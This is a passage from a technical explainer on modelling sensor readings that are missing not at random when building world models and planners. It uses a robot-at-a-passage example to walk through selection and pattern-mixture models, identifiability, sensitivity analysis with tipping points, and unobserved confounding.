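| MCAR | Not tested | The MCAR algorithm learned M exactly within 100 observations |
| Simple MAR | The second algorithm and AIMI converged | The second algorithm converged, but AIMI did not |
| MNAR, identifiable | AIMI converged | Not tested |
| MNAR, unidentifiable | AIMI's policy came close to the optimum | No algorithm did much better than the baseline |

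The policies converged where the estimates of M did. Making a weaker assumption about missingness when a stronger one held was safe, but on the MCAR version of *Predator* the simple MAR algorithm needed far more data than the MCAR algorithm.

AIMI's worst-case error remained large in every version of *Predator*, however much data it had. When the predator loses its prey, both of the prey's coordinates go missing together, so their missingness is not independent. In its general form, AIMI uses entries that contain one coordinate to estimate how often the other is missing. The other is never missing in those entries, so more data of the same kind cannot correct the estimate.

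The two unidentifiable cases had very different results, so a builder cannot tell from unidentifiability alone how much worse a policy will be. In *ICU*, AIMI's assumptions were false, but it estimated the relevant parts of M well enough to produce a nearly optimal policy. The infection affects temperature, which is always visible, and this may have helped the doctor choose well. In *Predator*, according to the paper's appendix, all three algorithms' estimates stayed wrong, and the resulting policies did about as well as the baseline. The second algorithm can handle coordinates that disappear together, so its failure must come from the prey's ability to hide.

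PPO and POMCP did much worse in both environments, although both found the optimal policy when nothing was missing. The experimenters even gave POMCP the correct belief whenever its own broke down. However, SARSOP had the exact transition probabilities, while PPO and POMCP could use them only by running the simulator.

### A base rate from elsewhere

There is only one feature at the passage and nothing to group by, so all three algorithms divide 160 silences by 1,000 visits and estimate a 16% chance of silence whether the way is blocked or clear. The true rates are 70% when it is blocked and 10% when it is clear. Adding steam to the state would not help if the robot never recorded steam, because that would violate positivity.

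A longer log would not help either. In *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information*, Sadinle and Reiter (2019) call two descriptions of the full data *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of observed data. A world in which the way was blocked on 70 of the 160 silent visits is observationally equivalent to one in which it was blocked on six.

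One figure from outside the log is enough to choose between them. Suppose maintenance staff have checked the passage at random times and found it blocked 10% of the time. Then about 100 of the robot's 1,000 visits should have been blocked and about 900 clear. The sensor reported 30 blockages and 810 clear passages, so it gave no reading on about 70 blocked visits and 90 clear ones. The probability of a missing reading is therefore about 70/100 when the passage is blocked and 90/900 when it is clear. The planner needs no other information about M.

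Sadinle and Reiter give the general formula. If π is the share of values that are missing, then

E[Y | missing] = (E[Y] − (1 − π) · E[Y | recorded]) / π

Y is 1 when the passage is blocked and 0 when it is clear, so this is (0.10 − 0.84 × 0.0357) / 0.16 = 0.4375, the share of silent visits on which the passage was blocked.

Dividing by π magnifies any error in the outside figure. Each percentage point added to the base rate implies 10 more blocked visits among the 160 silent ones, which raises the estimated share of silent visits that were blocked by 6.25 points. Sadinle and Reiter advise checking that the outside figure covers the same period and population as the data and uses the same definitions. Staff who inspected the passage only in summer, or who counted a half-open door as a blockage, would supply the wrong number. The log allows a limited check, because the base rate must lie between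 3%, if every silent visit was clear, and 19%, if every one was blocked.

One base rate may not be enough if missingness also depends on other recorded variables. For example, if the sensor fails more often at night, the overall rate of blockages does not determine whether a blockage raises the chance of a missing reading more at night than by day. Sadinle and Reiter therefore assume that the effects of the recorded variables and the hidden value are additive on a suitable scale.

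### Known and unknown dynamics

The transition function can also supply a base rate, although Wendland and colleagues use it only for planning and not for estimating M. Suppose the robot now returns often enough to find the same blockage again. A blocked passage is still blocked on the next visit 55% of the time, while a clear one becomes blocked 5% of the time. In the long run, the way is blocked on 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10% of visits, as before. If the chance of silence depends only on whether the way is blocked at the time, a long log will show the following results for visits that come after a report:

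| Previous report | Next visit: "blocked" | Next visit: "clear" | Next visit: silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocked" | 16.5% | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| "Clear" | 1.5% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

A robot that knows the transition probabilities can use pairs of consecutive visits to work out what fraction of blockages its sensor reports. On the visit after a report of "blocked", the way is still blocked 55% of the time, but the sensor reports a blockage on only 16.5% of these visits, so it reports 0.165 / 0.55 = 30% of blockages. The robot could not get this rate from the overall totals of reports and silences.

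A robot that knows the sensor reports 30% of blockages can reverse the same arithmetic to calculate that the way stays blocked with probability 0.165 / 0.30 = 0.55. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) calls learning a dynamical process with state-dependent gaps a challenging and active area of research, but reports ideal results when the chance of a gap in each state is known.

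A builder who knows neither and counts only pairs of consecutive reports will get the dynamics wrong. In those pairs, a blocked passage stays blocked 16.5 / (16.5 + 40.5) = 29% of the time, and a clear one becomes blocked 1.5 / (1.5 + 85.5) = 1.7% of the time. With these probabilities, the passage would be blocked on 2.4% of visits in the long run, or 24 in 1,000, which is fewer than the 30 blockages the sensor reported.

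In this example the log contains enough information to avoid the mistake. The four percentages for reports give four equations in four unknowns (two transition probabilities and two chances of silence), and solving them gives the correct values. The previous report serves as a shadow variable because it helps predict whether the way is blocked now but, given whether the way is blocked, is unrelated to whether the sensor reports. The equations have a unique solution because the two rows of the table differ. If blockages did not persist, the rows would be the same, and the builder would again need a figure from elsewhere. *Full Law Identification under Missing Data with Categorical Variables* (2024) cites a more general result that the full distribution is identifiable despite self-censoring if a condition called completeness holds and there are no colluders.

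In practice the solution would be imprecise, because only about 30 visits in 1,000 follow a report of "blocked", and about five of those would produce another. The solution would also be biased if steam lingered between visits. A report of "blocked" would then make steam more likely on the next visit, so the sensor would be silent more often than the blockage alone explains.

Speekenbrink and Visser solve a larger version of this problem by estimating the transitions and the probability that a reading is missing together. They record whether each reading is missing in a separate variable, whereas earlier work coded a missing reading as a special "null" reading. The separate variable makes it easier to add other influences on missingness.

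The dynamics are easier to learn without self-censoring. AIMI's counts do not use T, so a builder can estimate M first and then correct the transition counts by dividing, as above. But a transition is usable only if the log records the complete state before and after it. If each state is complete half the time, independently, only a quarter of the transitions are usable.

Wendland and colleagues' guarantee for the policy assumes that the transition function is known, and they leave learning it to future work. A builder who has only a learned world model has to take the base rate from a source that does not depend on the sensor's reports, because a model trained on those reports assumes that blockages are as common on silent visits as on the others. At the passage, such a model predicts a blockage on 3.6% of visits, or 36 in 1,000. Subtracting the 30 reported blockages leaves 6 for the 160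 silent visits, which is again about 3.6%.

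## Model missingness that depends on the hidden value

When the log can't be used to estimate how often each state causes a missing reading, and nobody can supply a base rate, the builder has to assume some relationship between the hidden value and whether its reading is missing. Statisticians usually state such an assumption through the joint distribution of the value y and an indicator m, which is 1 when the reading is missing and 0 when it arrived.

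### One distribution, two factorisations

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting that distribution:

p(y, m) = p(y) · p(m | y)

p(y, m) = p(m) · p(y | m)

The upper line is a *selection model*, which describes all the values and then how each value affects its own chance of being logged. The lower line is a *pattern-mixture model*, which describes how often readings go missing and then gives missing and recorded values separate distributions. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) credits selection models to the economist James Heckman and pattern-mixture models to Roderick Little, who published on them in 1993.

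For the passage, a selection model uses a blockage rate of 0.10 and silence rates of 0.7 when the passage is blocked and 0.1 when it is clear. A pattern-mixture model uses an overall silence rate of 0.16 and blockage rates of 3.6% for visits with a report and 43.75% for silent visits. Both models give the same four counts of 30, 70, 810 and 90.

They also agree on how strongly silence and blockage are linked. The odds of silence are 7:3 when the way is blocked and 1:9 when it is clear, so the odds ratio is (7/3)/(1/9) = 21. The odds of a blockage are 70:90 after a silence and 30:810 after a report, which gives the same ratio, (70/90)/(30/810) = 21. A silence raises the robot's odds of a blockage by a factor of only seven. The odds ratio is larger because it compares silent visits with reported ones, and a report lowers the odds of a blockage by a factor of three.

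Selection models often put the link on a logarithmic scale. With y = 1 for blocked and 0 for clear,

ln[P(m = 1 | y) / P(m = 0 | y)] = ψ₀ + ψ₁y

Here ψ₀ = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.20 and ψ₁ = ln 21 ≈ 3.04. If ψ₁ were zero, silence would have nothing to do with blockage. Applying Bayes' rule to this equation gives

p(y | m = 1) ∝ p(y | m = 0) · exp(ψ₁y)

so the same coefficient converts the distribution of recorded values into that of missing ones. This also holds for continuous readings such as distances.

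### Selection models

Heckman's model, from the 1970s, dealt with problems such as estimating wages when only people with jobs have them. Jansen, Hens and colleagues (2006), in *The nature of sensitivity in monotone missing not at random models*, describe it as a normal regression for the value combined with a threshold rule for whether the value is missing:

y = xβ + ε, recorded when wγ + u > 0

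Here x and w hold known variables, and ε and u are normal errors with correlation ρ. Let σ be the standard deviation of ε, and let u have a standard deviation of 1. The recorded values then have the average

E[y | recorded] = xβ + ρσ · φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. The last term is the bias. To separate it from the effect of x, an analyst has to trust the normal curve or find a variable that affects whether the value is recorded but not the value itself. At the passage, the age of the sensor's cable might be one. (A shadow variable, such as the previous report in a log of repeated visits, is the reverse.)

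In 1994 Peter Diggle and Michael Kenward built a similar model for studies that measure people repeatedly and lose some of them along the way. Molenberghs and Verbeke (2006), in *The Diggle-Kenward model for dropout*, give a typical form. The measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the log-odds that a participant drops out at time j are

ψ₀ + ψ₁yⱼ + ψ₂yⱼ₋₁

The previous measurement, yⱼ₋₁, is on record, but dropping out would hide the present one, yⱼ. If ψ₁ is zero, the data are MAR, and if ψ₂ is also zero, they are MCAR. Fitting the model is slow because it requires averaging over the possible values of every missing yⱼ, and the likelihood tends to be rather flat. Because the log never contains the value of a missing yⱼ, the estimate of ψ₁ depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution and logistic formula.

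In a world model, a selection model would be a network that takes the latent state and a reading and returns the probability that the reading gets through. It suits a builder who knows the sensor, because an engineer can bench-test the sensor in steam and count its failures. Planning also requires this form. Wendland and colleagues' missingness function is a selection model.

### Pattern-mixture models

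A pattern-mixture model has a separate term, p(y | m = 1), for the distribution of the missing values. The builder cannot estimate this term from the log and has to assume it, usually by borrowing from some group of records in which the value is present.

Suppose a robot sends three temperature readings as it descends a shaft, and contact never returns once it is lost. The first reading is the same on every descent. On 80 descents the robot sent all three readings, and 8 of these were too hot at the second reading. On 20 more it lost contact after the second reading, and 8 of these were too hot at that point. On some other descents it lost contact after the first reading. How likely is it that the second would have been too hot? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emputation*, set out three common restrictions, which give very different answers here:

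| Restriction | Descents it borrows from | Chance of being too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | All three readings arrived | 8/80 = 10% |
| Available-case | The second reading arrived | 16/100 = 16% |
| Nearest-case | Contact failed one step later | 8/20 = 40% |

When readings stop for good, the available-case restriction is equivalent to MAR. Yang and colleagues credit this result to *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models*, by Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues. The nearest-case restriction makes sense if robots that fail at neighbouring times are alike, as they might be if heat cuts the contact. Any log is consistent with all of these restrictions, so the choice has to be based on knowledge of the shaft and the radio.

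At the passage, all three give 1/28 because only one group has a reading to borrow from. A builder who thinks the visits without a reading are worse has to specify how much worse, for instance by multiplying the odds by 21.

A builder could implement this in a world model by giving the prediction network the missingness indicator as an input, so that it predicts one distribution for readings that arrive and another for those that don't. This form is easier to use when the evidence is about the missing readings. If a second sensor finds the way blocked on 21 of 48 visits that returned no reading, the builder can enter 43.75% directly. With a selection model, the builder would first have to convert that figure into how often readings go missing when the way is blocked and when it is clear.

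### A shared hidden cause

In a *shared-parameter model*, the value doesn't affect the gap and the gap doesn't affect the value, but a hidden variable b affects both:

p(y, m) = Σ_b p(b) · p(y | b) · p(m | b)

Steam is such a variable. In the earlier breakdown of the 1,000 visits by humidity, the sensor gave no reading on five out of six visits with steam, whether or not the way was blocked, and always gave a reading when there was no steam. The totals were unchanged, so this model also matches the log.

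The shared-cause model differs from the selection model when the robot checks twice. Suppose the steam lasts for the whole visit and each check in steam fails independently. One silence then proves that there is steam, which puts the probability of a blockage at 43.75%, and a second silence doesn't change that probability. In the selection model with independent silences, the second silence raised it to 84.5%. With the second sensor available at a cost of 2, the robot should use it after two silences if the probability is 43.75%, for an expected reward of 3.6. At 84.5%, the sensor isn't worth its cost, and the robot should wait. The builder can test which model is right without seeing the passage, by having the robot repeat its check after a silence. The repeat would be silent 83% of the time under the shared-cause model and 36% under the selection model.

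The families overlap. Crouchley and Ganjali (2002) generalised Heckman's model to cover both dropout that depends on the current value and dropout linked to the values by shared random effects. In one of the simpler models in *Model-based Clustering with Missing Not At Random Data* (2021), missingness depends only on a record's hidden class.

A shared cause is easy to add to a world model because the model already has a latent state that drives everything else. Like Dreamer, which it builds on, the model in *Contrastive World Models* (2026) has no part that predicts whether an observation will arrive. A builder could add a part for p(mₜ | sₜ), include −ln p(mₜ | sₜ) in the training loss, and give mₜ to the encoder so that a missing observation can change the estimated state. Steps without an observation would then contribute to training, which they don't in Dreamer.

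Kim and colleagues found that a latent state can lack a quantity that the observations never reveal. A loss for predicting silence would push the latent state to track steam even if no image showed it. But the model would also have to learn that steam goes with blockages, and it cannot learn this from the silences alone. It could learn it from reports from steamy visits or from logged rewards, though the rewards would reveal a hidden blockage only after the robot had driven into it.

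This form is a good choice when several sensors fail together, or when gaps come in runs that follow some lasting condition.

### Two models, one log

Suppose a builder fits two selection models to the passage log. One assumes that the sensor is silent equally often in both states, and the other lets silence depend on the state:

| | Constant silence | State-dependent silence |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of blockage | 1/28 | 0.10 |
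| Chance of silence when blocked | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Chance of silence when clear | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Expected reports of "blocked" | 30 | 30 |
| Expected reports of "clear" | 810 | 810 |
| Expected silences | 160 | 160 |
| Blocked visits among the silent ones | 5.7 | 70 |
| Odds ratio between silence and blockage | 1 | 21 |

The fit is perfect in both cases, with a log-likelihood of −569.1 for each, so no statistical test on this log could distinguish them. The three proportions in the log must add up to one, so only two are free, but a selection model for the passage has three parameters. Any number of blocked visits from 0 to 160 among the silent ones would fit equally well.

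Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) show in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this is not limited to small examples. For any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, they construct an MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. They rewrite the fitted model in pattern-mixture form and replace only the distribution of the missing values given the recorded ones. They keep how often each pattern of gaps occurs and how the recorded values are distributed within it. The likelihood of the log depends only on the parts they keep, so the fit stays the same.

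For counts like those at the passage, the replacement divides the silent visits between blocked and clear in the same proportions as the reported ones. This split gives 160 × 30/840 = 5.7 blocked visits and 154.3 clear ones, and turns the state-dependent model into the constant one.

The general version of their recipe needs a correction, however. It fills the gaps from the fitted model's overall distribution. For the state-dependent model, the base rate is 0.10, which puts 16 blocked visits among the silent ones. The filled-in model matches the log, but its silence rates are 35% when the way is blocked and 15% when it is clear, so it is still MNAR, with an odds ratio of 3. According to *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026), the recipe yields an MAR model if and only if filling the gaps this way leaves the overall distribution of values unchanged,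 a condition the paper calls *completion-invariant missingness*. Here the fill lowers the base rate from 10% to 4.6%, so the condition fails. Repeating the fill with each new base rate gives 7.4 blocked visits among the silent ones, then 6.0, and eventually 5.7. For data with finitely many possible values, the paper cites an older proof that an MAR explanation always exists, provided that the overall distribution may change, as it does here from 10% to 1/28.

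Their condition is weaker than MAR when there are at least two patterns of gaps. An analyst who needs only overall averages can rely on it, but a planner usually can't. In one of their examples, three values are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The third value is +1 three times out of four when it alone is missing, but one time in four when the second is missing too. The deviations from 50% cancel, so an analysis that ignores the missingness still gets the correct overall figure of 50%. But an agent that assumed 50% at each gap would be using the wrong probability every time.

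Molenberghs and colleagues apply their theorem to a survey taken a month before Slovenia's independence plebiscite, in which many respondents answered "don't know". They wanted to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote yes. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them reproduced the observed answers exactly but disagreed about the missing ones. All four had the same MAR counterpart, which gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for using an MAR model as the main analysis. It is good evidence about that survey, but at the passage, using an MAR model would give a base rate of 3.6% instead of 10%.

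Data can still contradict some MNAR models despite the theorem. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows this by counting parameters. If two yes-or-no variables can each go missing, a log can contain nine kinds of record, with eight free proportions. A model that assumes enough independence to need only seven parameters must constrain those proportions, so a log can contradict it. In the Slovenian survey, likelihood ratio tests suggested that the five models with fewer than eight parameters fitted badly. However, the data cannot rule out MAR in general without further assumptions.

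### Two cows

An MNAR model with a continuous variable can appear to avoid this problem because the assumed shape of the distribution supplies the missing information. A study of dairy cows shows that this information can be fragile.

The data are the milk yields of 107 cows in two consecutive years. In the second year 27 of them caught mastitis, an infection of the udder that reduces the yield, so nobody knows what they would have produced in good health. Many dairy scientists believed that high-yielding cows were more likely to catch it. Diggle and Kenward fitted their model to these yields and found strong evidence that the data were MNAR. Hens, Aerts and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel weighted influence measures*, report the estimates:

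| | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in yield, in thousands of litres | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Effect of first-year yield on the log-odds of a gap | 0.27 | 2.25 |
| Effect of second-year yield on the log-odds of a gap | 0 (fixed) | −2.54 |

Twice the difference in log-likelihood was 5.11. By the usual chi-squared standard, a value that large would occur about 2% of the time if the data were MAR. The MNAR estimates also cut the average rise in yield by more than half, which changes the practical conclusion. Together, the two effects equal −2.54 times the rise in yield minus 0.29 times the first-year yield. Under this model, then, mastitis mostly struck cows whose yield would have risen little or fallen.

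Kenward (1998) reanalyzed the data in *Selection models for repeated measurements with non-random dropout*. When he removed two cows with unusually large increases, the evidence for MNAR disappeared. It also disappeared when he kept all the cows but modeled second-year yield, given first-year yield, with a t distribution instead of a normal distribution. The t distribution's heavier tails make extreme values less surprising. He concluded that a plausible model of the data does not need the MNAR assumption.

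Both cows' yields were recorded, but they could still affect the estimate because a normal curve is symmetrical. A curve wide enough to allow two very large increases also predicts some large decreases. Few of the recorded cows had large decreases, so the model accounts for the shortfall by placing such cows among the 27 with missing yields. A t distribution can accommodate two extreme cows without becoming much wider elsewhere.

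Jansen and colleagues found that a record can also produce false evidence of MNAR because its average level or its correlation over time is unusual, even if nothing is odd about why its values are missing. Kenward's example was exceptionally clear because the two cows stand out on a simple plot, but nobody would see such outliers in the latent space of a world model.

A builder who estimates ψ₁ from a range sensor's log should therefore refit the model with heavier tails and without the few most extreme runs. If ψ₁ changes a lot, the estimate reflects the assumed curve more than the sensor. Even if the estimate is stable, a bench test or a follow-up of some gaps would be better evidence. The ambiguity is easy to see in the yes-or-no readings at the passage because they involve no assumed curve.

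### Deep generative models

Most deep generative models for incomplete data average over the missing values and maximise the likelihood of the recorded ones. *Order-Agnostic Autoregressive Modelling with Missing Data* (2026) points out that this likelihood is not enough for unbiased learning under MNAR. An early remedy, *not-MIWAE* (2020), extends a variational autoencoder, a network that generates data from a latent vector. The method adds a second network that models the probability that each value is recorded, given all the values, including the missing ones. Together, the two networks form a selection model.

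A flexible network doesn't determine which model is right, though. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, object that models like not-MIWAE do not address identifiability, so training can produce any of several distributions that match the observed data. *Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (2021) introduced GINA to address this problem, but Xie and colleagues say it needs auxiliary variables that may not be available.

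Xie and colleagues instead assume no self-censoring and independent gaps, as the AIMI algorithm does, but only after also accounting for some hidden factors. They prove that the data determine the full distribution if every record also has some minimum chance of being complete. In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform a lumbar puncture for suspected Alzheimer's disease based on earlier examinations and the patient's wishes, without knowing what the spinal fluid would show. Xie and colleagues' assumptions rule out the self-censored silences at the passage. The hidden factors don't help, because they must be independent of the data, and steam is not independent of blockages.

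In *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random*, Sim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fill gaps in time series with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. They first train it on recorded values, some of which they hide. The model then fills the gaps, while a second network, the "pattern recognizer", steers it towards values that would make the actual pattern of gaps likely. They alternate this step with training both networks on the completed data.

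They tested it by deleting values from complete data sets under an MNAR rule. On new data, the average error was 15% lower than the best competitor's for electricity transformers, 37% lower for share prices and 4% lower for road traffic. Only part of this improvement came from modeling the missingness. For share prices, the error was 0.254 with the full method, 0.306 without the pattern recognizer, and 0.406 when they also averaged over possible fills instead of committing to one. By this comparison, the recognizer accounts for about a third of the drop from 0.406 to 0.254. A good model of how the series behaves can matter more than a model of its gaps. On the transformer data, not-MIWAE had an error of 1.311, against 0.782 for a diffusion model with no missingness component, even though the deletion rule came from the not-MIWAE paper.

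Engineers often test imputation by hiding readings that arrived and comparing the imputed values with the true ones. This test can understate the error on values that are missing not at random (MNAR). On the transformer data, the error of Sim and colleagues' model was 0.124 on the hidden readings and 0.663 on the values that the MNAR rule had removed, more than five times as large.

Sim and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their training, each round increases the likelihood of the recorded values and the gaps. This would not help at the passage, because both models in the table above already have the highest possible likelihood. Suppose exact calculations replace the networks, and training starts with the silent visits divided into 5.7 blocked and 154.3 clear. The next round estimates the silence rates from that division, uses them to divide the visits again, and gets the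 same numbers. If training starts with 70 blocked and 90 clear, those numbers don't change either. A model that first learns from the reports, with a recognizer that begins neutral, starts at 5.7 blocked and stays there.

Sequences can contain more information than this, since an earlier report may help predict a hidden value, but state-dependent gaps remain difficult. In *Closing the Loop*, the paper's own time-series generator scored best in all 30 comparisons with MNAR gaps, but every method did worse than with random gaps at the same overall rate. One deletion rule made the steps with the largest values about a quarter as likely to appear in the data as under random deletion. The observed data then no longer determined the true distribution, so the ranking shows which method came closest to it but not whether any was accurate enough for planning.

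Yang and colleagues use a pattern-mixture approach in which the assumption about the missing values, called a restriction, is an explicit setting. Their network receives the recorded values, random noise in place of the missing ones, and the pattern of gaps. During training, it learns to reproduce recorded values that the software hides. The restriction determines which records are used for training and which of their values are hidden. Under the complete-case restriction, for example, the network trains only on complete records, with values hidden to match each pattern of gaps. Changing the restriction changes the training examples, while the network stays the same. Because the data cannot show which restriction is correct, Yang and colleagues recommend training under several plausible ones and checking whether the conclusions change.

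## Measure how much a decision depends on the assumption

A builder who cannot find out why readings are missing can still find out whether the reason would change what the robot should do. In a *sensitivity analysis*, an analyst repeats a calculation under different assumptions about the missing values and notes where the result changes. The log cannot show which assumption is right, because an MAR model can fit it as well as an MNAR one, but the best action may be the same under all the plausible ones. The analyst should:

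1. Choose a parameter with a plain meaning, with one value that corresponds to MAR.
2. Set a range for it and write down the reasons before seeing any results.
3. Recompute the result at values across the range.
4. Report the value at which the decision changes, and whether it lies inside the range.

In medicine, official bodies ask for sensitivity analyses. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, notes that the US National Research Council recommended in 2010 making them standard in clinical reporting. Since 2019, the international guideline on drug trial statistics has had an addendum, ICH E9(R1), on sensitivity analysis and estimands (the quantities a trial sets out to estimate). Yet of the 61 medical registry studies of patient-reported health that Eriksson reviewed, 24 stated no strategy for missing data, and none reported the value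 at which its conclusion would change.

### The robot's tipping point

At the passage, a convenient parameter is the odds ratio between silence and blockage, or how many times higher the odds of a blockage are when the sensor is silent than when it reports. A value of 1 means that silence has nothing to do with blockage. On visits with a report, the odds of a blockage are 30:810, or 1:27. Multiplying these by an assumed odds ratio gives the odds during a silence:

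| Assumed odds ratio | Silent visits that are blocked | All visits that are blocked | Expected reward for proceeding in silence | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 7.9 | Proceed |
| 3 | 10.0% | 4.6% | 4.0 | Proceed |
| 5.4 | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0 | Either |
| 10 | 27.0% | 7.3% | −6.2 | Wait |
| 21 (true value) | 43.8% | 10.0% | −16.3 | Wait |
| 50 | 64.9% | 13.4% | −29.0 | Wait |

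Waiting earns 0, so the decision flips at 5.4, which is the *tipping point*. The builder cannot get the true value of 21 from the log, but can calculate the tipping point from the payoffs and the reports:

tipping point = (gain if clear / loss if blocked) × (reports of "clear" / reports of "blocked") = (10/50) × (810/30) = 5.4

If a collision cost 500 instead of 50, the tipping point would be 0.54, and the robot should wait even if silence carried no information. At a cost of 50, sampling error alone gives the tipping point a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 7.8, because there are only 30 blocked reports.

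Few people can judge an odds ratio directly, so it helps to convert it to rates. An odds ratio of 5.4 corresponds to a passage that is blocked on 5.7% of all visits, and to a sensor that returns no reading on 47% of blocked visits and 14% of clear ones. Maintenance staff may have an opinion about the blockage rate, and a sensor engineer may have one about the failure rates.

### Delta adjustment

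This arithmetic is enough for one yes-or-no reading. When other recorded variables help to predict the missing one, analysts often combine multiple imputation with *delta adjustment*. Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, describe it for a yes-or-no variable y. The analyst fits a model to the records that contain y, then adds a fixed amount δ to the log-odds wherever y is missing:

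ln[P(y = 1 | x, m) / P(y = 0 | x, m)] = φ₀ + φx + δm

Here x holds the recorded variables, and m is 1 if y is missing and 0 otherwise. The analyst uses this model for multiple imputation, then repeats the whole procedure with other values of δ. For the robot, δ is the log odds ratio, so the tipping point is ln 5.4, or about 1.69. An engineer could train a world model on each completed log and see at which δ the resulting policy changes.

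Leacy and colleagues applied the method to a survey of HIV in Zambia, where nearly a third of adults had no test result. People who already know they are HIV-positive may be more likely to refuse a test. The estimated prevalence was 18.1% under MAR and 24.9% if the odds of infection were five times higher among people without a result than among comparable people with one.

The survey had also asked people for the result of their last test. Almost everyone who reported a positive result and took the new test was positive again, so there was little reason to adjust that group. When Leacy and colleagues applied the factor of five only to people who reported a negative result or refused to disclose it, the estimate was 21.3%. Using different values for different groups can narrow the range of results considerably.

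A value of δ has meaning only for a particular set of variables in x. The passage robot's odds ratio is 21 if x leaves out the humidity at the entrance to the corridor, but 1 if x includes it. A builder who adds an input to a model therefore has to justify the range of δ again.

When the missing value is a number, the analyst adds δ directly to the imputed value. Eriksson simulated a treatment that raised patients' health scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the analysis estimated 1.2. He then lowered the imputed scores by δ in the treated group and by a third of δ in the untreated group. The estimated benefit fell to zero at δ = 7.2, and its 95% interval already included zero at δ = 4.7. When the true benefit was 4 points, the tipping point was δ = 30.5.

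Eriksson considers 7.2 borderline plausible because he puts the observed differences between patients who did and did not respond at 4 to 6 points. This comparison is doubtful because the differences he cites are 0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations in characteristics such as age and other illnesses. Differences of that size in the score would be only 1 or 2 points, given the simulation's residual standard deviation of about 8 points.

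The choice of which values to shift also matters. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*, a trial with people who have mild cognitive impairment, adds δ to the imputed outcomes in both groups. If equal shares of the two groups are missing, this shift cancels out of the comparison, and no value of δ would change the conclusion. An analyst who compares two policies should therefore let the departure from MAR differ between them.

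### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski took the extreme case, in which the missing values could be anything possible. For the passage, the overall share of blocked visits is

0.84 × (30/840) + 0.16 × q

where q is the unknown share of silent visits that are blocked. Setting q to 0 and then to 1 gives the limits of 3% and 19% used earlier to check an outside base rate. The interval is 16 percentage points wide because 16% of the readings are missing, and a longer log would not narrow it. In the Zambian survey, the same calculation gives a prevalence between 11.7% and 43.5%.

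Such *no-assumption bounds* are often too wide to choose an action. A robot that proceeds in every silence, and otherwise follows the reports, earns between 0.1 and 9.7 per visit on average, while one that waits in every silence earns 8.1. The bounds show that proceeding in every silence will not lose money overall, but not whether it is better than waiting. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of Manski's bounds for comparing actions.

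A weak assumption can narrow the bounds. If the builder is sure only that silence never makes a blockage less likely, the lower bound rises from 3% to 3.6%. If the odds ratio is also at most 5, the upper bound falls from 19% to 5.5%, and proceeding is the better choice. Nearly all the narrowing comes from the limit of 5, so the builder has to defend that limit.

### Arguing for a range

Evidence for a range of odds ratios has to come from outside the log. The random follow-up of 48 silent visits with the second sensor gave a 95% interval of 30% to 58% for the share that were blocked. This corresponds to odds ratios from about 12 to 37, all well above 5.4, so the robot should wait.

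A bench test might instead support a range in which the robot should proceed. If the sensor failed in 20% of trials with an obstacle and 15% of trials without one, over many trials, the odds ratio would be about 1.4, and a builder could defend a range of 1 to 3. But the trials have to reproduce the conditions that accompany a real blockage. A test with a dry pallet would leave out the steam and support a range that excludes the true value.

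With vaguer evidence, the range may still include 5.4. If staff can say only that the passage is blocked between 5% and 12% of the time, the odds ratio could be anything from 3.9 to 35. The builder then has to follow up some of the silences or choose an action that is safe across the whole range.

### Hidden reasons behind logged actions

Small uncertainties can grow over a sequence of steps. Suppose the builder knows that the base rate of blockages is 10%, but knows only that a silence is between two and seven times as likely when the way is blocked as when it is clear. After one silence, the probability of a blockage is between 18% and 44%. After three independent silences, it is between 47% and 97%.

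A log of someone else's decisions adds another difficulty. Suppose a human operator controls the robot on the 160 silent visits and can see the passage through a window. She proceeds on 81 of the 90 clear visits and 7 of the 70 blocked ones. Proceeding earned 5.2 on average in the log, but a robot that couldn't see the passage and always proceeded would average −16.25. This is *unobserved confounding*, in which something missing from the log affected both the action and its result.

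Confounding is closely related to MNAR data because the log omits the reward for whichever action the operator did not take. On 63 of the 72 visits when she waited, the reward for proceeding is missing because she saw an obstacle. However, confounding requires a decision-maker who knew something that the log omits, and MNAR readings do not. A robot that logs everything it acts on creates no hidden confounding, even if steam stops its sensor from returning readings. An operator who acts on what she sees through a window can confound a log even if its sensor readings are missing completely at random.

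The *marginal sensitivity model* limits how much the hidden information u could have changed the odds of an action a in a recorded state s:

1/Λ ≤ [π(a|s,u) / (1 − π(a|s,u))] / [π(a|s) / (1 − π(a|s))] ≤ Λ

π is the probability that the person took the action, and Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. To correct the logged average, an analyst would weight each reward by π(a|s)/π(a|s,u). These weights are unknown, but the model keeps them between π + (1 − π)/Λ and π + Λ(1 − π), where π is short for π(a|s). The worst case gives as much weight as possible to the worst rewards.

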